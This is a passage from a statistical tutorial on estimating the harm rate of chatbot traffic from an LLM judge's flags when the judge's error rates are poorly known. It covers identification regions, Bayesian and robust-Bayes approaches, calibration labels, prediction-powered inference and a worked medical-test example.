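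Equal error rates are not a safe assumption, even with the same judge and prompt. A judge's sensitivity depends on which harms the traffic contains, so an update that changes the mix of harms can also change the sensitivity. Stoye discusses a similar problem with swab tests. Their sensitivity may depend on the amount of virus infected people carry, which can differ between people tested because of symptoms and people screened without them.

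A developer can avoid assuming that the judge's error rates are equal for both versions by applying the same limits to each and letting the rates vary within them. But with a sensitivity of at least 0.70 and a specificity of at least 0.85, the old harm rate could be anywhere from 0 to 14.3% and the new one anywhere from 0 to 11.4%, so the developer could no longer tell whether harm rose or fell.

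### Probabilities inside the identification region

The posterior also assigns probabilities to harm rates that the verdicts cannot exclude. After unlimited verdicts with a flag rate of 0.10, the developer's posterior gives a 60% probability that more than 5% of conversations are harmful. Another analyst with the same verdicts and a different prior would get a different probability.

| Prior | Probability that θ is above 5% | Probability that θ is above 10% |
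|---|---|---|
| Flat on θ, Se at least 0.70, Sp at least 0.85 | 60% | 17% |
| Beta(1, 19) on θ, same limits | 33% | 5% |
| Flat on θ, Se at least 0.70, Sp at least 0.95 | 100% | 35% |

The first two priors lead to the same identification region, but the first makes a harm rate above 10% more than three times as likely as the second does. No number of verdicts will bring the two analysts who hold these priors closer to agreement. Each percentage is correct for its prior, and a reader can adopt it only by accepting that prior.

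### The dispute over non-identified parameters

Statisticians have argued since the 1970s about whether such probabilities are worth reporting. They mostly agree about the mathematics but disagree about what it means to learn from data.

Dennis Lindley remarked in 1971 that "unidentifiability causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach", as quoted by San Martín and González. He reasoned that a prior with a total probability of one always leads to a well-defined posterior. Kadane argued in the mid-1970s that identification is a property of the likelihood, so it is the same whether or not the analyst is a Bayesian. The two views are compatible, because an analyst can calculate a posterior for the harm rate even when the harm rate isn't identified.

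Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, accepts that the analysis is always possible with a proper prior but warns that there is no "Bayesian free lunch", because the data are completely uninformative about some quantities. The prior and posterior distributions of those quantities are identical. In the running example, one such quantity is the percentile at which the true harm rate falls within the limiting posterior. The developer considers every percentile equally likely before seeing any verdicts and still does after seeing a million.

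#### When updating improves on the prior

Neath and Samaniego (1997), in *On the Efficacy of Bayesian-Inference for Nonidentifiable Models*, ask whether the posterior estimate is better than the estimate the analyst would have given without data. Kadane had averaged over the data an analyst might see, and on that average, updating cannot hurt if the prior is right. Neath and Samaniego instead take the information from the experiment as given, and find that the posterior estimate can be worse than the prior estimate even as the sample grows without limit.

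Suppose the developer uses the Beta(1, 19) prior, which has a mean of 5%, with the original limits on the error rates. After unlimited verdicts with a flag rate of 0.10, the posterior mean is 4.0%. If the true harm rate is 6.25%, the developer's estimate was off by 1.25 percentage points before it collected any data and is now off by about 2.3.

The verdicts correctly excluded harm rates above 14.3%, to which the prior had given a probability of about 5%. Removing those rates lowered the mean, but the true rate was already above the mean, so the estimate became less accurate. In this example, updating improves the estimate only if the true harm rate is below about 4.5%.

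With a flat prior on θ, the estimate before any data is 50%. The posterior mean of 6.1% is closer to every harm rate in the identification region, so updating helps whichever of those rates is true. Neath and Samaniego describe which priors lead to improvement in a binomial model with two unknowns, and conclude that Bayesian updating tends to be useful there. In the developer's case, the improvement mostly reflects how poor the initial estimate of 50% was.

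#### Whether the posterior teaches anything new

San Martín and González are more critical. They argue that data only ever update the identified parameter, and apply this to a diagnostic test with unknown prevalence, sensitivity and specificity. The analyst can calculate posterior means for all three, but the data provide information only about the apparent prevalence. Unless the analyst warns them about this, readers may wrongly conclude that the data measured the true prevalence. San Martín and González say a Bayesian analysis of such problems offers only "illusory solutions".

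A small example in the paper, with three possible explanations and two possible observations, shows how a posterior can move without distinguishing between explanations. The first observation has probability 1/2 under the first explanation and 1/3 under each of the other two. If all three explanations start with equal probability, seeing the first observation raises the first explanation to 43% and lowers the other two to 29% each. The second and third remain equally likely, however many more observations are made. San Martín and González recommend merging them and reporting only their combined probability. For the developer, this would mean reporting a posterior for the flag rate but not for the harm rate.

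A more confident prior does not by itself identify θ. San Martín and González show that a prior can identify a parameter only by giving some values a probability of exactly zero, which they call a dogmatic constraint. If the developer's prior is concentrated around Se = 0.85 and Sp = 0.95, the limiting posterior for θ will be narrow, but it will not be a single point unless the prior rules out every other combination of error rates that fits the same flag rate.

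Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, agree that the data never revise the prior for the non-identified parameters given the identified ones. They still find Bayesian analysis appealing in such models, partly because data can change beliefs about a non-identified parameter if the prior links it to an identified one. The developer's prior links the two by making high harm rates more likely to produce high flag rates. The merging that San Martín and González recommend would discard what the developer has legitimately learned, including that the harm rate cannot exceed 14.3%.

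Gelman (2014), in *How to think about “identifiability” in Bayesian inference?*, proposes treating identifiability as a matter of degree, measured by how far the posterior has moved from the prior. In the comments on this blog post, Radford Neal objects that the standard definition is clear and depends only on whether different parameter values produce the same distribution of data, not on the prior or the observed data.

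The developer's case supports Neal. Its posterior changes a lot, from a flat distribution between 0 and 1 to one that ends at 0.143, so Gelman's measure would give it a high score. But nearly all of that change comes from the first thousand verdicts, and the score would not show that the next million will change the posterior very little. In the discussion, Gelman agrees to stop using the word "identifiability" in a Bayesian context.

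### Gustafson's test of the posterior's shape

If we could learn only the region from unlimited data, the prior alone would determine the posterior's shape inside it. Gustafson tested this in a 2011 technical report by scoring different distributions over the region.

His score is the negative logarithm of the density that a distribution assigns to the true value, so a lower score is better. The Bayes risk is the average score over true values drawn from the prior. If two distributions differ in Bayes risk by d, the one with the lower risk typically assigns the true value a density e^d times as high.

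He compared four distributions, all for unlimited data:

- the limiting posterior, which uses everything the data reveal;
- the region-only posterior, which uses the prior but learns only where the region's ends are;
- the prior for the unknown quantity, cut off at the ends of the region;
- a flat distribution over the region.

He did this for a randomized trial in which some participants do not take their assigned treatment, and for a study of how a gene changes the effect of an environmental exposure, where researchers have no joint data on the gene, the exposure and the disease.

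| Difference in Bayes risk | Randomized trial | Gene and environment |
|---|---|---|
| Region-only posterior minus limiting posterior | 0.0235 | 0.0029 |
| Cut-off prior minus region-only posterior | 0.1409 | 0.1540 |
| Flat distribution minus region-only posterior | 0.0880 | 0.1892 |

The first row shows what the data add beyond the location of the region. In the trial, the limiting posterior typically gives the true effect a density 2.4% higher than the region-only posterior does. In the gene study, the gain is 0.3%, which Gustafson considers negligible in practice. Adding the first row to each of the others shows that the limiting posterior beats the two simpler distributions by 12% to 21%. Gustafson concludes that the shape is useful, although most of its advantage comes from the prior.

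Different trial data can lead to the same region but give the posterior a different shape within it. The width of the region depends on the total share of participants who would ignore their assignment. The shape also depends on how that share divides between people who would always take the treatment and people who never would, because each group contributes one unknown average outcome to the overall effect. The posterior peaks towards the middle of the region when the groups are similar in size, since their unknowns partly cancel, and is flatter when one group is much larger.

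With a single judge, the data cannot affect the shape in this way. The upper end of the developer's region is q/0.70, so anyone who knows the region can calculate the flag rate q, which is the only information the verdicts provide. For a given region, the shape therefore depends only on the prior, and Gustafson notes that the gain in the first row is then exactly zero.

The prior may still help if it is right. If we draw true settings from the developer's prior and keep those with a flag rate of 0.10, the limiting posterior's density at the true harm rate is typically about 9% higher than that of a flat distribution over the region. But if the true harm rate is 13%, the limiting posterior's density there is 70% lower than the flat distribution's.

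Gustafson also checked what happens when the prior is wrong. He kept the analyst's prior for the trial and changed the prior that generated the shares of each type of participant. The limiting posterior still did better than the flat distribution after an extreme change, which he took as a sign of considerable robustness.

However, this check could not have failed. The data reveal the shares of each type, so changing the prior for those shares doesn't affect the shape of the posterior. The shape depends on the prior for the two unobservable average outcomes, and Gustafson left that prior correct. The result is therefore not evidence that a developer can safely use a wrong prior for sensitivity and specificity.

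### Using every prior the data cannot revise

Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, divide the prior into two parts. One is the prior for the identified parameter, here the flag rate q, which the data can revise. The other is the prior for the remaining unknowns given that parameter, which here determines how likely each harm rate is at a given flag rate. The data can never revise this second part, so it affects the answer at every sample size, and an analyst who cannot justify it has reason to worry.

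Their remedy is to keep a single prior for the identified parameter and use every possible prior for the rest. The only requirement is that each of these priors gives a total probability of one to the settings compatible with the identified parameter. Bayes' rule turns this collection of priors into a collection of posteriors, which the analyst can summarize in three ways:

- the lowest and highest probability that any posterior in the collection gives to a statement;
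- the range of posterior means;
- a robust credible region, which has at least the stated probability under every posterior in the collection.

The developer can calculate all three without a complicated sampler by drawing flag rates from their posterior and calculating the region for each draw. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions*, a 2026 paper on models of the oil market, describes a similar calculation, which finds the ends of the identified set for every posterior draw of the identified parameters.

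| After 1,000,000 verdicts | Developer's single prior | Every unrevisable prior |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean of θ | 0.061 | 0 to 0.143 |
| 95% interval for θ | 0.003 to 0.125 | 0 to 0.144 |
| Probability that θ is above 5% | 60% | 0% to 100% |
| Probability that θ is below 15% | 100% | 100% |

The robust interval is only about 18% wider than the ordinary one. The bigger drawback is that we can only rule out harm rates outside the region, and can't give useful probabilities for those inside it. One permitted prior puts all its weight on harm rates near zero and another puts all its weight near 14.3%, so the probability of a harm rate above 5% could be anything.

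The loss of precision can be large in practice too. In the 2020 working-paper version, Giacomini and Kitagawa apply the method to a structural vector autoregression, a model economists use to estimate how shocks such as a change in interest rates affect the economy. Every 90% robust credible region they report contains zero. When they restricted only the signs of some responses, the standard Bayesian results depended largely on the unrevisable prior. Adding restrictions that set some responses to zero narrowed the estimated range and made the results depend less on the choice of prior.

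Giacomini and Kitagawa suggest reporting the single-prior and multiple-prior analyses together, though they do not claim that everyone should use many priors. Readers can then see how much of the result comes from the data and the stated restrictions, and how much from the part of the prior that the data cannot revise. This suits the developer because both analyses rely on the assumed limits on sensitivity and specificity, but only the single-prior analysis depends on the distribution chosen above those limits.

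#### Restricting the collection of priors

An analyst might try to reduce this drawback by allowing only some of the unrevisable priors. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026) shows that this can introduce an inconsistency. The paper compares two ways to make a cautious decision with a collection of priors. The first is to choose a complete plan before seeing the data, to minimize the worst expected loss under any prior in the collection. The second is to wait for the data, update every prior, and then minimize the worst expected loss under the resulting posteriors.

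In Lim's example, an official must decide whether to approve a policy. The policy's effect in an earlier study was either −2 or 2, with equal probability, and its effect in the official's own population is within 1 of that. The official believes the average effect in this population is zero. The official will also receive a signal that identifies the study's result correctly with probability p. Before the signal arrives, always approving the policy has a worst expected loss of zero. If the official instead finds the worst expected loss of always approving separately for each signal and averages the two, the result is 2p − 1, or 0.8 for a signal that is right 90% of the time.

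Better information has made the same plan look worse, because the worst cases for the two signals come from different priors. Together, these worst cases imply an average effect below zero, which the official had ruled out. Lim proves that waiting for the data avoids this problem only if the restrictions on the collection of priors apply separately to each identified set, as they do in Giacomini and Kitagawa's full collection.

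The developer could have the same problem if it allowed every prior with an average harm rate of 5%. That restriction connects the developer's beliefs at different flag rates, so updating each prior separately could bring in beliefs it had excluded. Limits on the judge's sensitivity and specificity do not cause this problem if the developer allows every prior within them.

#### Choosing an estimate without the unrevisable prior

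Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, apply the same approach to decisions. One of their rules for setting interest rates minimizes the worst posterior expected loss over all the economic responses that are consistent with the data. If the developer had to report one number and wanted to minimize the worst expected squared error, the equivalent rule would give 7.1%, the middle of the region. That estimate could be off by at most 7.1 percentage points, while the posterior mean of 6.1% could be off by as much as 8.2.

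Another option is to report probabilities about the region itself. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* does this with a *posterior capacity functional*, which gives the probability that the region overlaps a chosen range of values. After a million verdicts, the probability that the developer's region extends above 12% is almost exactly one. The verdicts therefore almost certainly leave harm rates above 12% possible, but that doesn't make such rates likely. This probability is also the highest that Giacomini and Kitagawa's method would give to a harm rate above 12%.

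### Wording for an honest report and a misleading one

The developer could report its results honestly as follows:

> Our judge flagged 10.0% of 1,000,000 randomly chosen conversations. We have not measured its sensitivity or specificity on this traffic. If it catches at least 70% of harmful conversations, at most 14.4% of conversations are harmful. These verdicts do not rule out a harm rate of zero. If we also treat all harm rates, all sensitivities above 70% and all specificities above 85% as equally plausible, our 95% credible interval for the harm rate is 0.3% to 12.5%. This interval depends on those assumptions, and judging more conversations would barely narrow it.

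If the developer had also tested the update, it could add:

> After the update, the flag rate fell from 10.0% to 8.0%. If the judge's error rates were the same on both versions, the harm rate fell by at least about two percentage points. We have not checked whether they were.

A misleading report could use the same analysis:

> We analysed 1,000,000 conversations and found that 6.1% were harmful (95% credible interval 0.3% to 12.5%). There is an 83% probability that the true harm rate is below the 10% our judge flagged. Our latest update reduced harm by 20%.

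The figures in the first two sentences are correct for the developer's prior, but the report doesn't mention the prior. A reader would probably assume the interval reflects sampling error and that a larger study would narrow it. The 83% comes from the assumed distributions of the judge's error rates, although it looks like a finding about the judge's tendency to overstate harm. The last sentence treats a 20% fall in flags as a 20% fall in harm. Harm fell by at least 20% if the judge's error rates stayed the same, but it may have risen if they changed.

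## What extra information identifies the harm rate, and what does not

The developer could report only a range for the harm rate because the flag rate gives one equation for three unknowns. New information can identify the harm rate only if it adds more equations than unknowns, and most of the data a developer can collect cheaply doesn't do that.

### Cheap data that leave the problem in place

Judging another million conversations measures the same flag rate again. Running the same judge again on the same conversations may not expose its mistakes, because a judge that takes a dark joke for a threat will probably do so every time.

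Repeated runs measure how consistent the judge is, but it can make the same mistake every time. Suppose the developer runs the judge three times on each conversation and gets identical verdicts. The 100,000 flagged conversations could still all be harmful or all harmless. An analyst who assumed that mistakes were independent from run to run would wrongly conclude that the judge makes none and that the harm rate is exactly 10%, because independent mistakes would rarely repeat three times.

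Splitting the traffic into K groups, for instance by topic or country, gives K flag rates and therefore K equations. Even if the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in every group, these equations have K + 2 unknowns, namely the K harm rates and the two error rates. If the error rates differ between groups, there are 3K unknowns.

Splitting traffic into groups can still narrow the range of possible harm rates. Suppose 90% of the traffic has a flag rate of 0.05 and the other 10% has a flag rate of 0.55, for an overall rate of 0.10. If a better-than-chance judge has the same error rates in both groups, its specificity must be at least 0.95 and its sensitivity at least 0.55. The overall harm rate then lies between 5.3% and 18.2%, whereas the overall flag rate alone would allow anything from 0% to 100%. But this range depends on equal error rates, and groups with very different flag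 rates probably contain very different conversations, so the judge's error rates may differ too.

Many judges can also report a confidence score, but the scores alone do not identify the harm rate. If the score has ten levels, the shares of conversations at each level give nine independent numbers. There are nineteen unknowns: the harm rate, nine numbers for the distribution of scores among harmful conversations, and nine for the distribution among harmless ones. The developer is therefore ten equations short, compared with two for a yes-or-no verdict.

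Assumptions about the judge's scores could identify the harm rate, but we cannot test them using the verdicts. If the scores form two clear clusters, these might separate harmful conversations from harmless ones, or rude ones from polite ones. The average score would equal the harm rate if the scores were calibrated, so that 30% of conversations scoring 0.3 were harmful, and likewise for every other score, but we need labels to check this. Shen and colleagues use confidence scores more cautiously, sorting outputs into groups by score and then collecting human labels in every group.

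### Labels and the variance they leave

A calibration set is a set of outputs that have both a trusted label and a verdict from the judge. Suppose reviewers label 100 harmful and 100 harmless conversations, and the judge correctly classifies 85 of the harmful ones and 95 of the harmless ones. These results give one equation for sensitivity and one for specificity. With the flag rate, the developer has three equations for three unknowns, and the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a harm rate of 6.25%.

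Chen and colleagues give the Fisher information for this design. Each labelled conversation from a random sample adds a diagonal matrix with positive entries for the harm rate, the sensitivity and the specificity. The rank of the information matrix therefore rises from one to three.

The error rates are now estimates, and their errors carry through to the harm rate. Differentiating the Rogan–Gladen formula shows by how much:

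- ∂θ/∂q = 1/J = 1.25
- ∂θ/∂Sp = (1 − θ)/J = 1.17
- ∂θ/∂Se = −θ/J = −0.078

The three estimates come from separate samples, so we can square each slope, multiply it by the variance of its estimate and add the results:

Var(θ̂) ≈ [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − θ)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² · Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

Here n is the number of verdicts, m₀ is the number of items labelled harmless, and m₁ is the number labelled harmful. Lee and colleagues use the same formula for the share of a model's answers that are correct. Only the first term contains n, so more verdicts cannot bring the variance below the sum of the other two. The following table gives the three terms in millionths.

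| Verdicts | From the flag rate | From specificity | From sensitivity | Standard error of θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,406 | 652 | 8 | 0.045 |
| 1,000 | 141 | 652 | 8 | 0.028 |
| 10,000 | 14 | 652 | 8 | 0.026 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 652 | 8 | 0.026 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 652 | 8 | 0.026 |

Specificity accounts for almost 99% of the floor, because its slope is fifteen times as steep as that of sensitivity. Unlike the floor without labels, this one falls as the developer collects more labels, but nearly all of the reduction comes from harmless ones. Increasing the number of harmless labels from 100 to 1,000 lowers the standard error from 0.0257 to 0.0085, while the same increase in harmful labels lowers it only to 0.0256.

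With a million verdicts and the original 200 labels, a simple 95% confidence interval for the harm rate runs from 1.2% to 11.3%. For small calibration sets, Lee and colleagues recommend an adjusted interval, which adds one correct and one incorrect verdict to each group of labels before calculating the error rates. The developer's adjusted interval runs from 0% to 10.4%. A harm rate of zero remains possible because the judge's true specificity could be 0.90, in which case the flags could all be mistakes. A judge with that specificity has about a 6% chance of getting 95 or more of 100 harmless conversations right.

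Lee and colleagues tested this interval in simulations with 1,000 verdicts, 200 labels, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. They ran 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true rates, and the interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. An interval based on the judge's raw score almost never contained it, except at a few of the 21 rates.

#### Which conversations to label

Since the two kinds of label are not equally useful, a developer with a fixed budget should not split it evenly. For a judge with low error rates, Lee and colleagues show that the interval is shortest when

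m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/q − 1) · √[(1 − Sp)/(1 − Se)]

They first label about ten examples of each kind to roughly estimate the error rates, then use the formula to divide the rest of the budget. For the developer, the formula gives 9 × √(0.05/0.15), or about 5.2 harmless labels for each harmful one. With 200 labels, the split is 168 harmless and 32 harmful, and the standard error falls from 0.026 to 0.020.

Minimizing the variance directly gives about 180 harmless and 20 harmful labels. The formula gives a different split because it uses the flag rate of 10% in place of the harm rate of 6.25%, but the standard error is 0.020 either way.

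### When the labels come from the same traffic

If reviewers label a random sample of the developer's own traffic, the share they find harmful is already an unbiased estimate of the harm rate. The judge is useful only if it makes that estimate more precise. Correcting the judge's flag rate with error rates estimated from the same labels can give a worse estimate than ignoring the judge.

Chen and colleagues compare several ways to combine the two kinds of data. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) starts from the judge's flag rate and subtracts the average gap between verdicts and labels in the labelled sample. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the labels and uses the judge to correct for an unrepresentative sample. Suppose reviewers find that 7% of 200 random conversations are harmful, and the judge flags 11.5% of them. The judge flags 10% of all traffic, so the sample probably overrepresents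 harmful conversations. PPI++ multiplies the 1.5-point difference between the flag rates by a weight, ideally about 0.52 for this judge, and subtracts the result from the reviewers' 7% to get an estimate of 6.2%.

Their variance formulas give the following standard errors for the developer's judge, with 200 random labels and unlimited verdicts.

| Method | Standard error of θ |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen with estimated error rates | 0.0203 |
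| Labels alone | 0.0171 |
| PPI | 0.0166 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 0.0131 |

Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has a lower large-sample variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimate unless the judge is perfect. They also prove that when labels and verdicts are binary, no standard estimator beats PPI++ with the best weight. Maximum likelihood, which fits the harm rate and both error rates to all the data at once, matches PPI++ in large samples. Combining a million verdicts with the developer's 200 labels in this way is as informative as having about 343 labels alone.

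Lee and colleagues work out when the Rogan–Gladen estimate beats labels alone. A judge that is equally accurate on harmful and harmless conversations must be at least 95% accurate if the harm rate is 6.25%, and at least about 85% accurate if it is 50%. They also estimated the error rates of seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. None of the judges was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human votes alone at any win rate. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

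Chen and colleagues simulated datasets of 2,000 outputs, of which 1%, 5% or 10% had labels. When the judge was weak, with sensitivity and specificity both 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen correction gave intervals about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

The gap was smaller but still large on real votes from Chatbot Arena. Chen and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using between 414 and 494 votes for each pair. They treated a random 10% of the votes as labels and used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges, whose estimated Youden indices ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. Over 1,000 random splits, the methods produced 90% intervals with these average widths:

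- 0.27 to 0.30 for PPI++, maximum likelihood and an equivalent estimator;
- 0.35 to 0.44 for PPI;
- 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen.

Even the best of these results is only weak evidence that the judges help. The 41 to 49 votes in the labelled sample would give an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide by the textbook formula, without any judge.

### Limits on the judge's error rates

Maximum likelihood can give implausible estimates of the error rates when labels are scarce. Shen and colleagues prevent this by restricting the judge's true and false positive rates to ranges taken from 75% credible intervals, which they calculate from the labels.

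One experiment used LLaMA-3.3-70B as the judge to estimate how often the language model Alpaca-7B gave unsafe answers. The limits reduced the mean squared error by about 9% compared with the best existing methods, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. Grouping outputs by the judge's confidence and fitting each group separately reduced this error by more than 30% with few labels. On a dataset of toxic comments, the two reductions reached about 9% and 23%.

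The labels still identify the harm rate here. Without them, the limits would give only an identification region. Limits derived from the same labels add no new evidence about the judge. They reduce variance but introduce a little bias, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover using the data twice in this way.

Their theory covers a simpler case, in which the analyst fixes both error rates at assumed values. If those values are wrong, the bias persists however much data the analyst collects. A small error in the false positive rate causes (1 − θ)/θ times as much bias as an equal error in the true positive rate. For the developer, that is fifteen times as much. Suppose the developer has a million verdicts and gets the sensitivity right, but fixes the specificity at 0.94 when it is really 0.95. By their approximation, fixing the error rates works better than estimating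 them freely only if the developer has fewer than about 250 random labels.

### When the labels come from somewhere else

Labels are expensive, so a developer may want to reuse a calibration set from an earlier test or another chatbot. The share of harmful conversations in that set may be very different from that in current traffic. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen estimate is still valid when the shares differ, but the more efficient alternatives are not.

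Suppose the developer's 100 harmful and 100 harmless conversations came from a red-teaming exercise, in which testers deliberately tried to provoke harm. The judge flagged 90 of the 200, or 45%, while reviewers had labelled 50% as harmful. PPI would add this five-point gap to the current flag rate of 10%, giving a harm rate of 15%. PPI++ with its usual weight would give about 22%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate would still be 6.25%, because it uses only the judge's separate error rates on harmful and harmless conversations.

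Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation that held the true rate in the new data at 50% and varied the rate in the calibration set from 25% to 75%. Only the Rogan–Gladen estimate remained unbiased. It therefore has a large variance in exchange for being able to use labels from a different mix of harmful and harmless outputs.

#### The assumption that error rates carry over

The Rogan–Gladen estimate still requires the judge to have the same sensitivity and specificity on the new data as on the calibration set. Using the same judge and prompt on both, which is Lee and colleagues' justification for this assumption, doesn't guarantee it, because accuracy also depends on the population of conversations. For example, harm may be more obvious in red-teaming conversations than in ordinary traffic, so the judge could easily have a higher sensitivity on them.

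*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tests what happens when the assumption fails. It compares Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with an answer key. Two other models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, act as judges. Gemma 3's true accuracy on biology questions was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. The table shows the estimated difference in points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

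| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared labels | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

When both models shared one calibration set, the corrected difference between them went in the wrong direction and was further from the truth than the raw verdicts. Both judges were much better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma 3's. Mistral Large, for instance, had a Youden index of 0.38 on Qwen but only 0.09 on Gemma 3. Using separate labels for each model removed the false certainty, but the judges were so weak that the Rogan–Gladen intervals became too wide to use. PPI++ gave the right direction but overstated the difference.

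The error in the estimate is so large because the correction divides by J. If harm is rare, an error of one percentage point in specificity shifts the developer's estimate by little more than one point when J is 0.80, but by more than nine points when J is 0.10.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and distrusting shared labels if the two values differ. This requires labels for every model, which removes much of the saving from sharing them. Fiedler acknowledges that passing this check doesn't guarantee that shared labels are reliable. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the difference in J was compatible with zero, but shared labels still produced estimates of −8.9 and −5.7 points, with intervals that excluded zero.

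The same J can also be consistent with very different harm rates. Suppose the developer's calibration set gives a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, but both rates are 0.90 on current traffic. J is 0.80 in each case. With a flag rate of 0.10, the developer would report a harm rate of 6.25% when the true rate is zero.

If the developer drops the assumption altogether, the old labels determine only the old error rates. Current traffic again provides one equation for three unknowns, so the harm rate is not identified, however many old labels there are. A weaker assumption gives a range. For example, if sensitivity is now within 10 points of 0.85 and specificity within 2 points of 0.95, a flag rate of 0.10 is consistent with any harm rate from 3.4% to 9.7%. More old labels and more new verdicts would not narrow this range, but labelling a random sample of current traffic would, because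 the error rates in that sample match those of current traffic, apart from sampling error.

### Two judges and two sources of traffic

A developer could try adding a second judge instead of collecting labels. Each conversation then gets one of four possible pairs of verdicts. The probabilities of these pairs sum to one, so only three are independent. The table counts equations and unknowns for several designs, assuming each judge's error rates are the same in every source of traffic.

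| Design | Equations | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, one source | 1 | 3 |
| Two judges, one source | 3 | 5 |
| Two judges, two sources | 6 | 6 |
| Three judges, one source | 7 | 7 |
| Two judges, two sources, related errors | 6 | 8 |

Lewis and Torgerson describe the six-equation and seven-equation designs for diagnostic tests. Both designs determine all the unknowns without labels if the tests make mistakes independently, but the two-source design also requires the harm rate to differ between the sources.

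Even with enough equations, an estimate can be too imprecise to be useful. Gustafson calculated in 2005 how precise the two-source design would be for 2,000 people, half from each source. Both tests had a sensitivity of 0.80, their specificities were 0.75 and 0.90, and average prevalence was 30%. When prevalence was 20% in one source and 40% in the other, the typical error in the estimated average prevalence was about 0.06. When the rates were 25% and 35%, it was about 0.12, and the error grew without limit as the two rates came closer together.

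An error of 0.12 is about what we would get by learning the true status of 15 people. A researcher who tested 2,000 people twice would have an identified model but still know little about the prevalence. For the same true values, Gustafson's non-identified model, which pools the two sources and relies on a rough prior, had a typical error of 0.015 or 0.037, depending on the prior. He concedes that luck may have played a part, since the priors happened to suit the true values. With a second set of true values, the identified model had the smaller error once the two prevalences differed by more than about 0.10 to 0.15.

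A developer can collect far more than 2,000 verdicts, and with a million, the error of 0.12 in Gustafson's calculation would shrink to about 0.005. But serious harm is rare, so the harm rates of two sources of traffic may differ by only about one percentage point. If the error grows in inverse proportion to that gap, as it roughly did in his calculation, a one-point gap would raise it to about 0.05.

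Collecting more verdicts also does not make two judges' mistakes independent. The same conversations may mislead both judges, especially if they learned from similar data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence of this. The study compared human reviews of 82 scientific papers with reviews by three AI models from different companies. Pairs of AI reviewers raised overlapping criticisms 21% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs of humans. The overlap includes valid criticisms, so it does not measure shared mistakes, but it is a reason not to assume that AI judges' mistakes are independent.

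Suppose two sources of traffic have harm rates of 5% and 15%, and two judges each have a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95. If the judges' mistakes have a correlation of 0.5 among harmful conversations and among harmless ones, an analyst who assumes the mistakes are independent will estimate harm rates of 7.4% and 16.3%, even with unlimited verdicts. The analyst will also mistake shared errors for accuracy and estimate each judge's sensitivity at 0.93 and specificity at 0.98. Labeling 200 randomly chosen conversations from the first source would estimate its harm rate with a standard error of 1.5 points, less than the 2.4-point bias, and would require no assumption about the judges.

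## Published estimates made with poorly known error rates

Researchers and companies often publish a rate measured with a test or classifier whose error rates they know only roughly. The flag-rate equation helps distinguish conclusions supported by the counts alone from those that depend on assumptions about the test.

### Two parasite tests that differ by 52 points

A group of 162 Cambodian refugees arriving in Montreal between July 1982 and February 1983 took two tests for the parasitic worm *Strongyloides*. The stool examination was positive for 40 (24.7%), and a blood test for antibodies (serology) was positive for 125 (77.2%). *Bayesian Estimation of Disease Prevalence and the Parameters of Diagnostic Tests* (Joseph, Gyorkos and Coupal, 1995) estimates how many were actually infected.

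Neither test was accurate. A stool examination is positive only when someone sees the parasite under a microscope, so it misses many infections but rarely gives a false positive. Serology can give a false positive by reacting to other organisms or to an infection that treatment has cured. Experts at the McGill Centre for Tropical Diseases helped set a 95% range for each error rate, and Joseph and colleagues converted these ranges into beta priors. For example, the prior for the stool test's sensitivity was Beta(4.44, 13.31), which carries about as much information as testing 18 people known to be infected. The prior for prevalence was flat.

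| | Stool examination | Serology |
|---|---|---|
| Positive results | 24.7% | 77.2% |
| Prior range for sensitivity | 0.05 to 0.45 | 0.65 to 0.95 |
| Prior range for specificity | 0.90 to 1 | 0.35 to 1 |
| Posterior median prevalence | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 95% credible interval | 0.41 to 0.98 | 0.23 to 0.99 |

Each column uses one test alone. The raw rates differ by more than 50 percentage points, but the posterior medians differ by only 6. If we treat the experts' ranges as firm limits, the identification region is 0.42 to 1 for the stool examination and 0.41 to 1 for serology, so the two results exclude almost the same prevalences. The credible interval for serology starts below its identification region, at 0.23, because the beta prior gives some probability to specificities below 0.35 and because a sample of 162 leaves some sampling error.

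The stool result depends heavily on the experts' view that the examination misses most infections. If its sensitivity were 0.90 and its specificity 0.95, the same 40 positives would imply a prevalence of 23%. The positive rate does set a lower limit on sensitivity. The data raised the lower end of the 95% interval for the stool test's sensitivity from 0.07 to 0.21 but left the upper end at 0.47. The interval for its specificity hardly changed.

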